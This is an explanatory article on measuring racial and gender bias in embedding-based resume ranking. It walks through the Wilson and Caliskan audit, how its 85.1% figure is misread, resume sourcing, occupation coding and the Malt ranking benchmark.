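# Using simulated candidate ranking to measure occupational and demographic bias in language models

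## Resume screening as a search problem

In resume screening, an employer narrows a large pile of applications to the few people it will interview. Software has done part of this work for years, and language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can now do it too. Simulated candidate ranking tests whether a language model treats applicants differently according to their race, gender or membership of some other group. An evaluator makes copies of each resume that differ only in the applicant's name, uses the model to rank all the copies against a job description, and counts which names reach the top of the list.

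*Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2024) divides recruitment into four stages. Employers source candidates through advertisements, outreach and referrals, screen them, interview some of them, then select one and negotiate an offer. Screening filters the pool by how well each person fits the job, and large companies with thousands of applications often use ranking tools for it. Mistakes at this stage are hard to see from outside. An applicant who gets no interview cannot correct a bad first impression and usually gets no explanation. In a survey cited in the paper, more than half of candidates had received no feedback after the screening and interview stages.

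A search engine does something very similar. It takes a query, compares it with a large number of documents, and lists the documents in order of relevance. In screening, the job description is the query and the resumes are the documents. The technical name for this kind of ranking is retrieval, and Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, built a bias audit on the analogy. It fits the first pass through the pile best, when a recruiter wants a shortlist to read properly. (It fits less well in another respect: a web page loses nothing by landing on page nine.)

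### From text to a ranking

To compare a resume with a job description, a computer must represent both as numbers. A model can do this with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, none of which has a readable meaning by itself. Texts with similar content have embeddings that lie close together. Older software looked for shared keywords, but embeddings can place "bookkeeper" near "accounts payable clerk", which shares no words with it.

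Embedding models usually begin as ordinary language models, which have learned to predict the next word of a text. Developers then put them through a further round of contrastive training. They give the model a query, a text that matches it and some texts that do not, and adjust the model so that the matching text's embedding moves toward the query's and the others move away. A common formula for the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

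loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the query and its match, each s⁻ is the similarity between the query and a non-matching text, and τ is a small constant that sets how heavily the loss weights the non-matching texts most similar to the query. When s⁺ is much larger than every s⁻, the fraction approaches 1 and the loss approaches 0. The formula has no term for skill or experience. Any feature of a text, including a name, can influence the embedding if it helped separate matches from non-matches in the training data.

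The usual measure of closeness between a resume r and a job description d is cosine similarity:

cos(r, d) = (r · d) / (‖r‖ ‖d‖)

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the products. The denominator divides by the embeddings' lengths, so that only their direction counts. A value of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. If the evaluator first scales every embedding to length 1, as Wilson and Caliskan did, the similarity is just the sum of the products.

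In a simplified example, an advertisement for a payroll accountant and three applicants each have an invented embedding of two numbers. The advertisement's embedding is (0.8, 0.6).

| Resume | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the job | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 | 1 |
| Office manager who kept the books | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 | 2 |
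| Swimming teacher | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.00 | 3 |

To turn a ranking into a decision, somebody has to set a cutoff, the rank or percentage above which resumes count as selected. If only one resume can be selected, the accountant goes forward; if two can, the office manager does too. Whether a score of 0.60 is good depends on the other applicants' scores.

Suppose the accountant's resume scores 0.97 under one name and 0.95 under another, and a rival accountant's scores 0.96. If there is one interview, the accountant gets it only under the first name. Against a rival at 0.80, the same 0.02 difference would change nothing. How much a gap in scores matters therefore depends on how closely the candidates' scores cluster around the cutoff.

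### The correspondence audit

Economists worked out how to isolate the effect of a name long before anyone screened resumes with a language model. Employers see more of an applicant than researchers do, so when Black and White workers with similar survey answers fare differently, the cause might be discrimination or something on the resume that the survey didn't cover. Some earlier studies sent matched pairs of actors to interviews, but coaching couldn't make two people identical, and the actors knew what the study was for. In a correspondence audit, the researcher instead sends employers fictitious applications that differ systematically only in a signal of group membership, usually the name, and compares the responses.

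In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 resumes in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. They typically sent four resumes per advertisement, two stronger and two weaker, and within each pair randomly gave one a White-sounding name (such as Emily Walsh) and the other an African-American-sounding name (such as Lakisha Washington). Employers called back 9.65% of the resumes with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points, or 50% more callbacks for White-sounding names. A White-sounding name increased callbacks about as much as eight extra years of experience.

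Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) report the largest successor in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 very large companies, aiming for 125 jobs at each company and eight applications to each job. Within 30 days, the companies had contacted about 25% of the applicants with distinctively White names and 23% of those with distinctively Black names. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for other differences between applications. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, give a figure of 1.6 points for the same experiment and describe it as the gap within employer and occupation. The 2.1-point figure is the average in the published article.

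The 2.1-point gap is only 9% in relative terms, far below the 50% in the 2004 study. Most of that drop comes from a higher contact rate. The companies contacted nearly a quarter of all applicants, about three times the rate in the older study, so a gap of similar size in points is a much smaller percentage. Anyone comparing audits, of people or of models, needs to check whether each gap is given in percentage points or in relative terms.

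Both experiments stop at the first contact, so neither measures who gets hired or at what wage. They also yield little information per application. In the Boston and Chicago study, employers called nobody back for 83% of the advertisements, and those cases don't show whether the employer preferred some names to others.

### A model in the employer's place

Some of these constraints disappear when a model takes the employer's place. Kline and colleagues spaced their pairs of applications a day or two apart so that companies would not notice the experiment. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer different resumes, so their comparison between names holds only on average across many employers. A model has no information about earlier applicants unless the evaluator supplies it. The evaluator can take one base resume (a resume with no name on it), make one version for each name being tested,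 and score every version against the same job. Any systematic difference between the scores then comes from the names. Gao and colleagues gave 24,024 such pairs to each of fourteen language models.

Simulated ranking also has drawbacks. No employer calls an applicant back, and the evaluator who sets the cutoff also decides what "selected" means. The 108 companies were separate sets of decision-makers, whereas even a million comparisons made with one model describe only that model under one set of instructions. An employer in Boston could call all four applicants or none of them, but in a ranking with a fixed number of places, one version can be selected only if another is left out. The results therefore depend partly on the candidate pool, the set of resumes ranked against one another.

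An evaluator could skip embeddings and ask a chat model whether to interview the applicant. A model used this way is a prompted screener. Gao and colleagues instructed the model to act as a hiring manager and answer with a single yes or no. This is closer than using embeddings to what a busy recruiter with a chatbot might do.

The simplest reason to treat resume screening as a search problem is that it takes less computation. A prompted screener has to process every resume with every job description and generate each answer piece by piece, while an embedding model processes each text only once. For 500 resumes and 500 jobs, the prompted screener has to process 250,000 pairs. The embedding model processes 1,000 texts and then does 250,000 cosine calculations like those in the table above, which an ordinary computer can do very quickly.

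Embeddings also avoid the variation in generated text, because computing them involves no random sampling. Chat models normally pick each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. This advantage is limited, since an evaluator can set the randomness of many chat models to zero, as Gao and colleagues did.

The better argument for similarity scores is that they give the evaluator more to work with. In the same audit, GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, gave different answers to the two members of only 5.8% of pairs. The other 94%, like the employers who called nobody, contribute nothing to the direction of the gap. Similarity scores can differ, even slightly, within any pair, and the evaluator can examine the embeddings that produced them. But an audit using these scores will also pick up differences far too small to change who gets an interview, and Wilson and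 Caliskan warn that irrelevant features of a prompt may still affect embeddings.

### Two kinds of bias

If an audit finds a gap between groups, the gap may reflect either a general demographic preference or occupational bias. A general demographic preference has the same direction and about the same size in every occupation. For example, the selection rate (the share of a group's resumes that fall above the cutoff) might be four points higher for White-associated names than for Black-associated names among accountants, engineers and teachers alike. Occupational bias changes with the occupation, typically following who already works in it. A model might select male names at a rate eight points higher than female names for engineering jobs, the same rate for accounting jobs, and a rate eight points lower for human resources jobs. The average gap across the three jobs is zero, so an evaluator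 who reports only the average will find no bias.

Human employers' bias can be similar across occupations or vary between them. The racial gap that Bertrand and Mullainathan measured did not differ significantly across the occupations and industries in their experiment. Gender gaps tend to vary by occupation. Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, reanalysed 57 audits from around the world and fitted a line relating the gap between women's and men's callback rates to the share of women in each occupation. On the fitted line, women's callback rate is 3.0 percentage points lower than men's in occupations with no women and 5.1 points higher in those with only women, and the two rates are equal at about 37% women. The plain average across studies was 1.2 points in women's favour, but Galos and Coppock see little scientific interest in this figure because it depends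 on which jobs researchers happened to choose. Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, found a similar pattern in 37 US audits with 243,202 applications. There was no significant gender gap overall, but the gender make-up of an occupation predicted the bias.

In the large-company experiment, too, the average gender gap was close to zero, while some companies favoured men and others women. But when Kline and colleagues separated the influence of the company from that of the job title, the standard deviation of the gender gap was about 2.6 points between companies and only 0.8 between titles, and they could not distinguish the title effects from noise. They sampled only entry-level jobs, so the range of occupations was narrow. Still, a gap that varies from job to job may reflect something other than the occupation, such as the employer or, with a model, the length and phrasing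 of the job description.

For embeddings, this distinction can be described geometrically. Suppose adding a name to a resume shifts its embedding by a small vector, a for one name and b for another, without much changing the embedding's length. The difference between the two versions' scores for job d is then roughly (a − b) · d. If this difference is positive and about the same for every job, the first name has a uniform advantage. If it is positive for engineering jobs and negative for human resources jobs, the model associates the names with different kinds of work. In real models, the size and direction of the shift also depend on the rest of the resume.

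Knowing which pattern is present helps an evaluator look for the cause. An advantage that stays the same across occupations points to something about the names themselves or to a default preference for certain groups, which is how Wilson and Caliskan interpreted the gaps in their audit. A gap that varies with the demographic makeup of each occupation's workforce points to associations between groups and jobs in the training text.

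The remedy also depends on the kind of bias. Deleting names reduces either kind only to the extent that names reveal group membership, and resumes reveal it in other ways. Mujtaba and Mahapatra recount how Amazon's abandoned screening tool inferred gender from the names of single-sex colleges. If the employer corrects the scores instead, one uniform adjustment could in principle cancel a general preference (whether the law would allow it is a separate question). This fails on the imaginary model with the engineers because its average gap is zero. An adjustment based on the average would change nothing, and one based on engineering alone would lower men's scores further in human resources, where they already trail. Occupational bias has to be measured and corrected job by job. It also does a different sort of damage, because it steers people toward the work their group already does, and Galos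 and Coppock point out that the occupations in which men have the advantage tend to be better paid.

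## One audit from start to finish

Wilson and Caliskan presented their audit in October 2024. They tested race and gender separately and then in combination, because a model could treat Black women, for example, differently from what you would expect from how it treats Black people and women in general. The documents and models are public, so anyone can follow the procedure.

### Resumes, jobs and names

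Wilson and Caliskan took resumes and job descriptions from two collections on Kaggle, a website where people share datasets, because resumes contain private information and job advertisements are usually taken down once the job is filled. The two collections labelled occupations differently, so the researchers used a US government tool to assign official occupation codes to the documents. They discarded codes assigned with less than 60% confidence, removed duplicates, and kept only occupations with at least 20 resumes and 20 job descriptions.

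That left 554 resumes and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations: chief executives, marketing and sales managers, miscellaneous managers, human resources workers, accountants and auditors, miscellaneous engineers, secondary school teachers, designers, and miscellaneous sales workers. The occupations are unevenly represented, with 133 resumes for accountants and auditors but only 20 for teachers.

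The audit used 20 first names for each of four groups: Black women (Latoya, Keisha), Black men (Jamal, Darnell), White women (Sarah, Kristine) and White men (John, Brent). The White names were about 5.5 times as common in ordinary text as the Black names, to mirror the US population. Every applicant had the surname Williams, which is very common in the United States and about equally likely to belong to a Black or a White person. Each base resume had 80 versions, one with each full name at the top.

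### Scores and selection

The three embedding models were E5-mistral-7b-instruct (e5 for short), GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. In April 2024 they had the best retrieval scores on a standard embedding benchmark among open models with at least a billion parameters. All three were built from Mistral-7B, a general-purpose language model, and SFR is e5 with further training. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated models would be.

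These models expect a short instruction along with the query. Wilson and Caliskan wrote ten, starting from "Given a job description, retrieve resumes that satisfy the requirements" and swapping in phrases such as "job posting" and "work histories". They scored each resume under all ten and took the average:

sim(r, d) = (1/10) Σ vᵣ · v_d,t

Here vᵣ is the resume's embedding, v_d,t is the job description's embedding with instruction t, and the sum runs over the ten instructions. Averaging keeps the wording of any single instruction from deciding the ranking. To save computation, the researchers also cut resumes off at 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words). The average resume had 1,154 tokens, so some longer ones lost their endings.

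Each resume was scored only against job descriptions in its own occupation, which gave 39,814 pairs. Repeating this with each of 80 names produced about 3.2 million scores per model.

The audit counted the top 10% of versions for each job description as selected. For example, the 20 teachers' resumes made 1,600 versions, so 160 were selected for each teaching job. Half the versions had White names and half had Black names. If names made no difference, each group should get roughly 80 of the 160 places.

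A chi-square test measures whether the actual split is further from equal than chance would readily explain:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

O is the number selected from a group, E is the number expected, and the sum runs over the groups. With two groups, chance produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A split of 95 to 65 is significant because it gives 15²/80 + 15²/80 = 5.6, but a split of 88 to 72 gives 1.6 and is not significant.

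For each pair of groups, Wilson and Caliskan ran 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation. The result of each test was a significant preference for one group, a significant preference for the other, or no significant difference.

### The relevance check

Before adding names to the resumes, Wilson and Caliskan tested whether the scores were related to the job. They compared each job description with resumes from its own occupation and from the other eight. Resumes from the job's own occupation scored significantly higher for every occupation and every model, by 0.0437 on average. The researchers took this as justification for using cosine similarity to simulate a first round of screening.

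An audit of this kind has to pass that check, but the check isn't demanding. It shows that the models can tell accountants from teachers. In the audit itself, the models ranked accountants against other accountants, and the check provides no evidence that they ranked the best accountants highest.

### Results

The table gives the percentage of tests with each outcome. The number of tests out of 27 is in brackets where the percentage corresponds to a whole number.

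| Comparison | First group preferred | Second group preferred | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White v Black | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male v female | 51.9% (14) | 11.1% (3) | 37.0% (10) |
| White male v White female | 18.5% (5) | 25.9% (7) | 55.6% (15) |
| White female v Black female | 48.1% (13) | 25.9% (7) | 26% (7) |
| Black female v Black male | 66.7% (18) | 14.8% (4) | 18.5% (5) |
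| White male v Black male | 100% (27) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |

Only e5 favoured Black names over White names in any test, and only GritLM favoured female names over male names in any test. GritLM was also the only model that favoured White women's names over Black women's in all nine occupations, and it favoured Black men's names over Black women's more often than the other models did. No model stood out for consistently favouring either White men's or White women's names over the other.

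In the comparisons that combine race and gender, Black men did worst. Their names lost to White men's in all 27 tests and to Black women's in 18. One might have expected Black women to do worst, since they belong to the less favoured group in both of the table's top two rows.

Wilson and Caliskan relate this to three hypotheses from psychological research on stereotypes. The first is that bias against a group defined by both race and gender is greater than the sum of the racial bias and the gender bias, and the results for Black men fit it well. The second is that the overall racial gap should resemble the gap between White and Black men more than the gap between White and Black women, which it does. The third is that the overall gender gap should resemble the gap among White people more than the gap among Black people. The gap among White people is closer, but neither gap matches the overall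 one in direction, since male names won more tests overall and female names won more within each race.

That last result is puzzling because male names beat female names in 14 tests overall, yet White men's names beat White women's in only five and Black men's beat Black women's in only four. Wilson and Caliskan write that the gender differences come largely from the preference for Black women over Black men, but that preference is the opposite of the overall result. The paper doesn't resolve this, though part of the answer may be that comparing two groups leaves the other two out of the ranking, so different versions end up near the cutoff.

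### What the 85.1% means

The best-known number from this audit, 85.1%, is the share of tests, across 27 combinations of model and occupation, that showed a significant preference for White-associated names. A press release from the University of Washington (2024) reported that the models favoured these names "85% of the time", which is easy to misread as meaning that a resume with a White name beats the same resume with a Black name 85 times out of 100.

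The 85.1% figure also doesn't measure the size of the advantage. There were 52 job descriptions for teachers, so each model made 52 × 160 = 8,320 selections for teaching jobs. If a single test covers all of them, a split of 4,250 White names to 4,070 Black names is statistically significant, with selection rates of 10.2% and 9.8%. That test would count toward the 85.1% as much as one in which every selected name was White.

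*AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds*, from Science News Explores, makes a larger error. It reports that the models preferred male-sounding names "nearly 90 percent of the time", but the correct figure is 51.9%. The 90% probably comes from subtracting from 100% the 11.1% of tests in which the models preferred female names, which counts every test without a significant difference as a preference for male names.

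Even the researchers' own summaries can lead readers to make this mistake. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) wrote in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* that Black men's names were "selected 0% of the time" in comparison with White men's. The 0% means that selected resumes with Black men's names did not significantly outnumber those with White men's names in any test, though many were selected. They also describe the tests without a significant difference as cases of selection "at equal rates", although a nonzero difference can be too small or too uncertain to reach significance.

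Two of the racial percentages, 8.6% and 6.3%, cannot come from 27 tests, because one test would be 3.7%, two would be 7.4% and three would be 11.1%. Wilson and Caliskan don't explain this. The racial figures may combine three cutoffs, making 81 tests. Then 69, 7 and 5 tests would be 85.2%, 8.6% and 6.2%. The small differences from the published figures could arise because they elsewhere drop decimals instead of rounding them (17 out of 27 appears as 62.9%) and seem to calculate the last percentage by subtraction. They also write that only e5 preferred Black names "at any threshold", which suggests they used more than one, although they describe only the 10% cutoff in their methods.

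However, the paper names only two occupations in which Black names were preferred, so this explanation can account for at most six such results (one model, two occupations and three cutoffs), not seven. Perhaps the list of occupations covers only the 10% cutoff. The 85.1% figure is about 23 of 27 tests.

### How large the gaps were

In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, the same group (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) later returned to the data to measure the size of the gaps. They point out that the 85.1% doesn't measure severity, though they too later read it as the chance that White candidates rank higher. They took the top 50 versions for each job and divided the lower of two groups' selection rates by the higher. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

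When GritLM ranked White and Black men's names, the average ratio was 0.763, or roughly 28 places against 22. The ratios for individual rankings ranged from 1.0 to 0.042, or 48 places against 2. The ratio was below 0.8 in 55.41% of rankings and below 0.666 in 20.72%. Nearly half of the rankings would therefore pass the four-fifths rule, even though GritLM significantly preferred White men's names in all nine occupations.

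The ratio always has the smaller rate on top, so it doesn't show which group was ahead. It also falls below 1 by chance. If a fair coin decided each of the 50 places, the ratio would be under 0.8 about 48% of the time. Real rankings differ from coin tosses because versions of the same resume tend to land close together, but the comparison shows that not all of the 55.41% can be attributed to bias.

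### Conclusions and limitations

Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the models "do not exhibit occupational biases" and instead treat White and male identities as a default. Their main reason is that the exceptions to this pattern did not match the makeup of the workforce. For example, GritLM preferred female names for engineers, although only 15.4% of US engineers in that category are women. They also conclude that Black men face the greatest disadvantage, as in some studies of human employers, and they call for policies requiring thorough audits of screening systems.

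Wilson and Caliskan acknowledge several weaknesses. Shortened resumes may differ from those that real applicants send. The automatic occupation codes are probably less accurate than codes assigned by hand, which seriously limits what the audit can establish about bias in any particular occupation. The audit covers only two races and two genders, and the researchers call names a "reductive and incomplete" way to represent race or gender.

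The racial result also depends on the choice of names, since it reversed when the White names were as rare as the Black ones. The paper presents this as evidence that the models are sensitive to name frequency. Shortening the resumes to a name and job title also changed the results. It is therefore risky to treat the 85.1% as a fixed property of these models, let alone of language models in general.

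### Other embedding models

The three models were among the best available in early 2024. Developers have released many embedding models since, but nobody appears to have repeated the full audit on them. The closest thing to a rerun is *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which applied the same kind of chi-square test to four commercial embedding models: mistral-embed from Mistral, embed-english-v3.0 from Cohere, and the small and large versions of OpenAI's text-embedding-3. These date from about the same time as the models in the original audit, so the results show how far its findings extend to other developers' models, but not whether embedding models have improved.

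Seshadri and colleagues kept the surname Williams but used 100 first names per group. Their main results come from 525 resumes that a language model wrote, using real ones as examples. They found similar results with 1,175 resumes from the Kaggle collection that the original audit used. For each job advertisement, they checked whether the four groups had equal shares of the top 5% or 10%.

All four models sometimes selected unevenly, but how often depended heavily on whether the researchers tested each job advertisement separately or combined the advertisements for each occupation. On average across the models, the split was significantly uneven for 3.66% of individual advertisements and 30.68% of occupations. Seshadri and colleagues attribute the increase mostly to the test, which can detect smaller gaps when it has more data, rather than to a real change in who was selected. Wilson and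 Caliskan also tested whole occupations, so some of their 85.1% may reflect the large number of selections in each test.

The models also differed in which gender they favoured, although both favoured White names. In the top 10% from Cohere's model, White women were the largest group 48.05% of the time and Black men 3.90% of the time. In the top 10% from Mistral's model, White men were the largest group 72.73% of the time and White women 5.19% of the time.

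More recent work uses different designs. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) tested nine embedding models on biographies and found substantial information about gender in all of their embeddings. Some of that information remained after the researchers removed explicit references to gender. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) is closer to the original method. It uses language models to write base resumes and to make versions that each differ in one demographic feature, then ranks them by cosine similarity. It calculates nine fairness measures from the rankings and corrects for the number of significance tests, because running many tests makes some false alarms likely.

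## Choosing jobs, resumes and a model, and checking that the ranking tracks qualifications

Resumes are harder to obtain than job descriptions, which are easy to find. Wilson and Caliskan took their resumes from Kaggle, while some later auditors had language models write them. The source of the resumes and the choice of embedding model both affect what auditors can conclude.

### Where the resumes come from

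A public collection is the simplest source of resumes. Its resumes have the uneven formatting and odd gaps of real applications, and anyone can repeat the audit with the same files. But the people they describe may never have agreed to this use, and a distinctive career can identify someone even after their name is deleted. The model may also have been trained on these resumes if its developers gathered text from the web.

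Recruitment companies hold far more resumes, and a few have built test sets from them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PJB*, assembled 197,674 Chinese resumes and 297 job descriptions from a recruiter's search logs. They removed names and contact details and restricted the data to offline evaluation and internal research. This protects the applicants but makes the results hard for outsiders to check. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ConFit v2*, knew of only one public dataset that matched resumes to jobs with real outcomes. It came from a 2019 Alibaba competition and is entirely in Chinese.

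If a language model writes the resumes, there is no applicant whose privacy needs protecting, and the evaluator can generate as many resumes for each occupation as the audit needs. But generated resumes tend to be more alike than real ones, so several groups base them on facts about real careers. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) starts with about 3,000 job histories derived from anonymised resumes and adds details from the US government's descriptions of what each occupation involves. For *JobResQA* (2026), researchers removed identifying details from real documents, had a model rewrite them, and reviewed the resulting 105 pairs of resumes and jobs by hand. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* (Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues, 2026) describes a research competition whose organisers generated resumes using statistics on which skills go with which jobs. Experts then judged how well the candidates matched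 the jobs.

Another risk is that a model may favour text it wrote. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote half of the synthetic resumes in one part of *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese recruitment benchmark, and reviewed each other's work. The benchmark also tests both models. Using two models to write the resumes at least lets researchers compare each model's results on its own half with its results on the other half.

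In a name audit, such a preference would not create a gap between groups by itself, because every version of a base resume has the same author. It could still change which base resumes land near the cutoff, where names matter most. The preference is a bigger problem when evaluating the quality of the ranking, because if one model writes the resumes and a closely related model ranks them, a high score may partly reflect similarities between the two models.

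### Sorting documents into occupations

An audit that compares occupations has to assign each document to an occupation. The US Standard Occupational Classification gives every occupation a six-digit code, and the first five digits identify a broader group, such as accountants and auditors. Wilson and Caliskan grouped documents by those five digits, using codes from a government tool called NIOCCS.

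Wilson and Caliskan's 60% confidence threshold was a compromise between reliable codes and a dataset large enough to cover a range of occupations. The percentage is NIOCCS's own rating, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular share of the codes is right. They cite a 2016 evaluation that found "fair" to "good" accuracy for codes of up to four digits, but they used five-digit codes. They also say NIOCCS did better on their documents than other coding tools. Even a correct code can cover a mixed group, as "miscellaneous managers" suggests.

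If the tool files a designer's resume under accountants, the resume will probably score badly for every accounting job and rarely be selected, so the error mostly just wastes a resume. A misfiled job description does more harm because it mixes one occupation's results into another's. Suppose a model favours male names by eight points for engineering jobs and female names by eight points for human resources jobs. If a fifth of the job descriptions in each group really belong in the other, both gaps shrink to (0.8 × 8) − (0.2 × 8) = 4.8 points. A general preference, with the same gap in both occupations, would not shrink. Such errors therefore push an audit toward the conclusion that Wilson and Caliskan reached, that the models have a general preference and no occupational bias.

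Coding a sample by hand shows how common the errors are, but people make mistakes too. In *JobHop v2* (2026), annotators spent about 60 hours labelling the contents of 200 resumes, and differed over date formats, section boundaries and judgement calls often enough to bias estimates of accuracy. The researchers therefore tested their system against the original labels, an edited set and a set made by an AI agent. An evaluator could similarly have two people code the same documents and repeat the audit on those where they agree.

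### What truncation removes

The 1,300-token limit in the 2024 audit is close to the normal length of a resume. *ConFit v3* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resumes it used for ranking averaged 1,238 tokens and the job posts averaged 576.

Truncating a resume can remove the applicant's education, skills or earliest jobs. It removes the most from the resumes of people with long careers, and it may affect some occupations more than others. The name is always kept because it is at the top, so it makes up a larger share of the remaining text.

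Wilson and Caliskan tested an extreme case by reducing each resume to a name and a job title. The share of gender tests with a significant difference rose from 63% to 85.2%, and the whole increase came from tests that favoured female names. In the race tests, the share favouring Black names rose from 8.6% to 33.3%. Cutting a few hundred words from a long resume should matter far less, but the experiment shows that length can change the direction of a result as well as its size. The simplest check is to repeat part of the audit with a higher token limit, which some small models now allow. EmbeddingGemma, an open model from Google, accepts about 2,048 tokens, according to *Semantic Candidate—Job Matching* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026).

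### Ranking accountants against accountants

Wilson and Caliskan's relevance check compared resumes across occupations, so a program that read only the job title at the top of each resume could pass it. Such a program would separate accountants from designers but give every accountant the same score.

This program would be useless in an audit. Because only their names would distinguish the accountants, even a tiny name effect would decide who was selected, and the audit would show severe bias in a tool that employers would have no good reason to use. A model that ranks accountants by their qualifications spreads out their scores, so the same name effect changes fewer selections. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator needs to test whether the model ranks candidates within an occupation by their qualifications.

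This takes graded relevance labels, which are judgements of how well each resume fits a job, for example from 0 (no fit) to 3 (excellent fit). The usual way to compare a ranking with these labels is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. It gives credit for each good resume and reduces the credit as the resume's rank gets worse:

DCG = Σ (2^rel − 1) / log₂(r + 1)

NDCG = DCG of the model's ranking / DCG of the best possible ranking

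Here rel is the resume's label and r is its rank. The sum usually stops at a fixed rank, so NDCG@10 counts only the top ten resumes. Suppose a model ranks three accountants for a payroll job and puts the best one second.

| Rank | Resume | Label | 2^label − 1 | log₂(rank + 1) | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General accountant, some payroll work | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 2 | Payroll specialist | 3 | 7 | 1.585 | 4.42 |
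| 3 | Auditor, no payroll work | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.00 |

The credits add up to 7.42. The best order would put the specialist first, for a total of 7 + 3/1.585 = 8.89, so the NDCG is 7.42/8.89 = 0.83. Even the worst possible order scores 0.61, so 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds. An NDCG means little without the score that a random order of the same resumes would get.

### Who decides what a good match is

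Hiring records provide labels for very few pairs of resumes and jobs. In the two datasets behind *ConFit v3*, fewer than 0.05% of the possible pairs have a recorded outcome. Yu and colleagues found that many resumes without an outcome looked stronger than the accepted one, probably because those people had never applied. When they removed the most confusing training examples, nearly two-thirds of the total, the model's NDCG@10 rose from 0.55 to 0.58.

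Other outcomes depend on things that no resume contains. *ConFit v2* attributes 43% of the errors it analyzes to reasons that nobody could identify from the documents. At the staffing company ManpowerGroup, Yashwant and colleagues found correlations of only 0.07 to 0.21 between their trained models' similarity scores and how far candidates got in the hiring process. They call these outcomes noisy measures of fit, affected by clients' preferences and candidates who don't turn up. Past hiring decisions can also mislead a bias audit, because if the employers discriminated, a model can score well on their decisions by discriminating in the same way.

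Researchers can instead ask people or a language model to judge the documents. For PJB, Wang and colleagues used two language models and checked the labels for about a fifth of the jobs by hand. The published labels include only good matches, an average of 7.55 per job, and the scoring treats all the other resumes as irrelevant. A model can therefore score lower for ranking a good candidate highly if that candidate's resume was never judged.

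### The Malt benchmark

The most complete public attempt to test ranking quality and bias together is *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026), from Malt, a French company that matches freelancers with clients. Jouanneau and colleagues point out that Wilson and Caliskan did not test their rankings against graded labels. The Malt benchmark has a graded label for every pair of documents.

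The researchers analysed 660,000 freelancer profiles and 124,000 project records to find common occupations and their associated skills. They grouped the job titles into 134 occupations, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote 4,019 synthetic profiles in English, French, Spanish, German and Dutch. The prompts varied experience, tone and layout, and asked for typing errors. The model also helped produce the 200 project briefs and 200 short searches used as queries. A smaller Gemini model scored every profile against every query from −2 (severe mismatch) to 3 (optimal match), which gave 1,607,600 labels. The NDCG calculation treats negative labels as 0.

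To check the model's labels, three members of the research team scored 80 pairs of briefs and profiles. Two people's scores were within one point of each other 85.7% of the time on average, and the model's score was within one point of a person's 87.3% of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and penalises large disagreements more, was 0.737 between people and 0.787 between the model and people. The model therefore agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. However, the sample covers only 80 of the 1.6 million pairs and includes no short searches.

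Jouanneau and colleagues also tested whether training on the synthetic data improves ranking on real data. They trained one copy of the embedding model Arctic Embed v2 on the synthetic data and another on an equal amount of Malt's historical data. On real interactions excluded from both training sets, the original model's NDCG@10 was 0.42, compared with 0.54 for the copy trained on synthetic data and 0.57 for the one trained on real data. Training on synthetic data therefore produced 80% of the improvement that training on real data did. This is good evidence that the synthetic matches resemble real ones, though it doesn't test whether the bias results also hold for real data.

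The profiles are less varied than the real ones, with a vocabulary of about 22,000 words compared with 33,000. They are also short, averaging 142 tokens, about an eighth of the length of the Kaggle resumes. They describe freelancers, mostly in white-collar technology work, so the benchmark provides little information about nurses or warehouse staff.

The table shows how well eleven embedding models ranked the profiles. The last column gives their scores on the multilingual version of the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), the standard general test.

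| Model | Parameters (millions) | NDCG@10, briefs | NDCG@10, short searches | MTEB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Embed v2 (large) | 568 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 58.36 |
| PPLX Embed | 596 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 65.41 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 596 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 64.65 |
| Arctic Embed (large) | 335 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 39.66 |
| Nomic Embed v2 | 475 | 0.60 | 0.59 | – |
| Arctic Embed (medium) | 109 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 39.33 |
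| Arctic Embed (small) | 33 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 39.84 |
| BGE-M3 | 568 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 54.59 |
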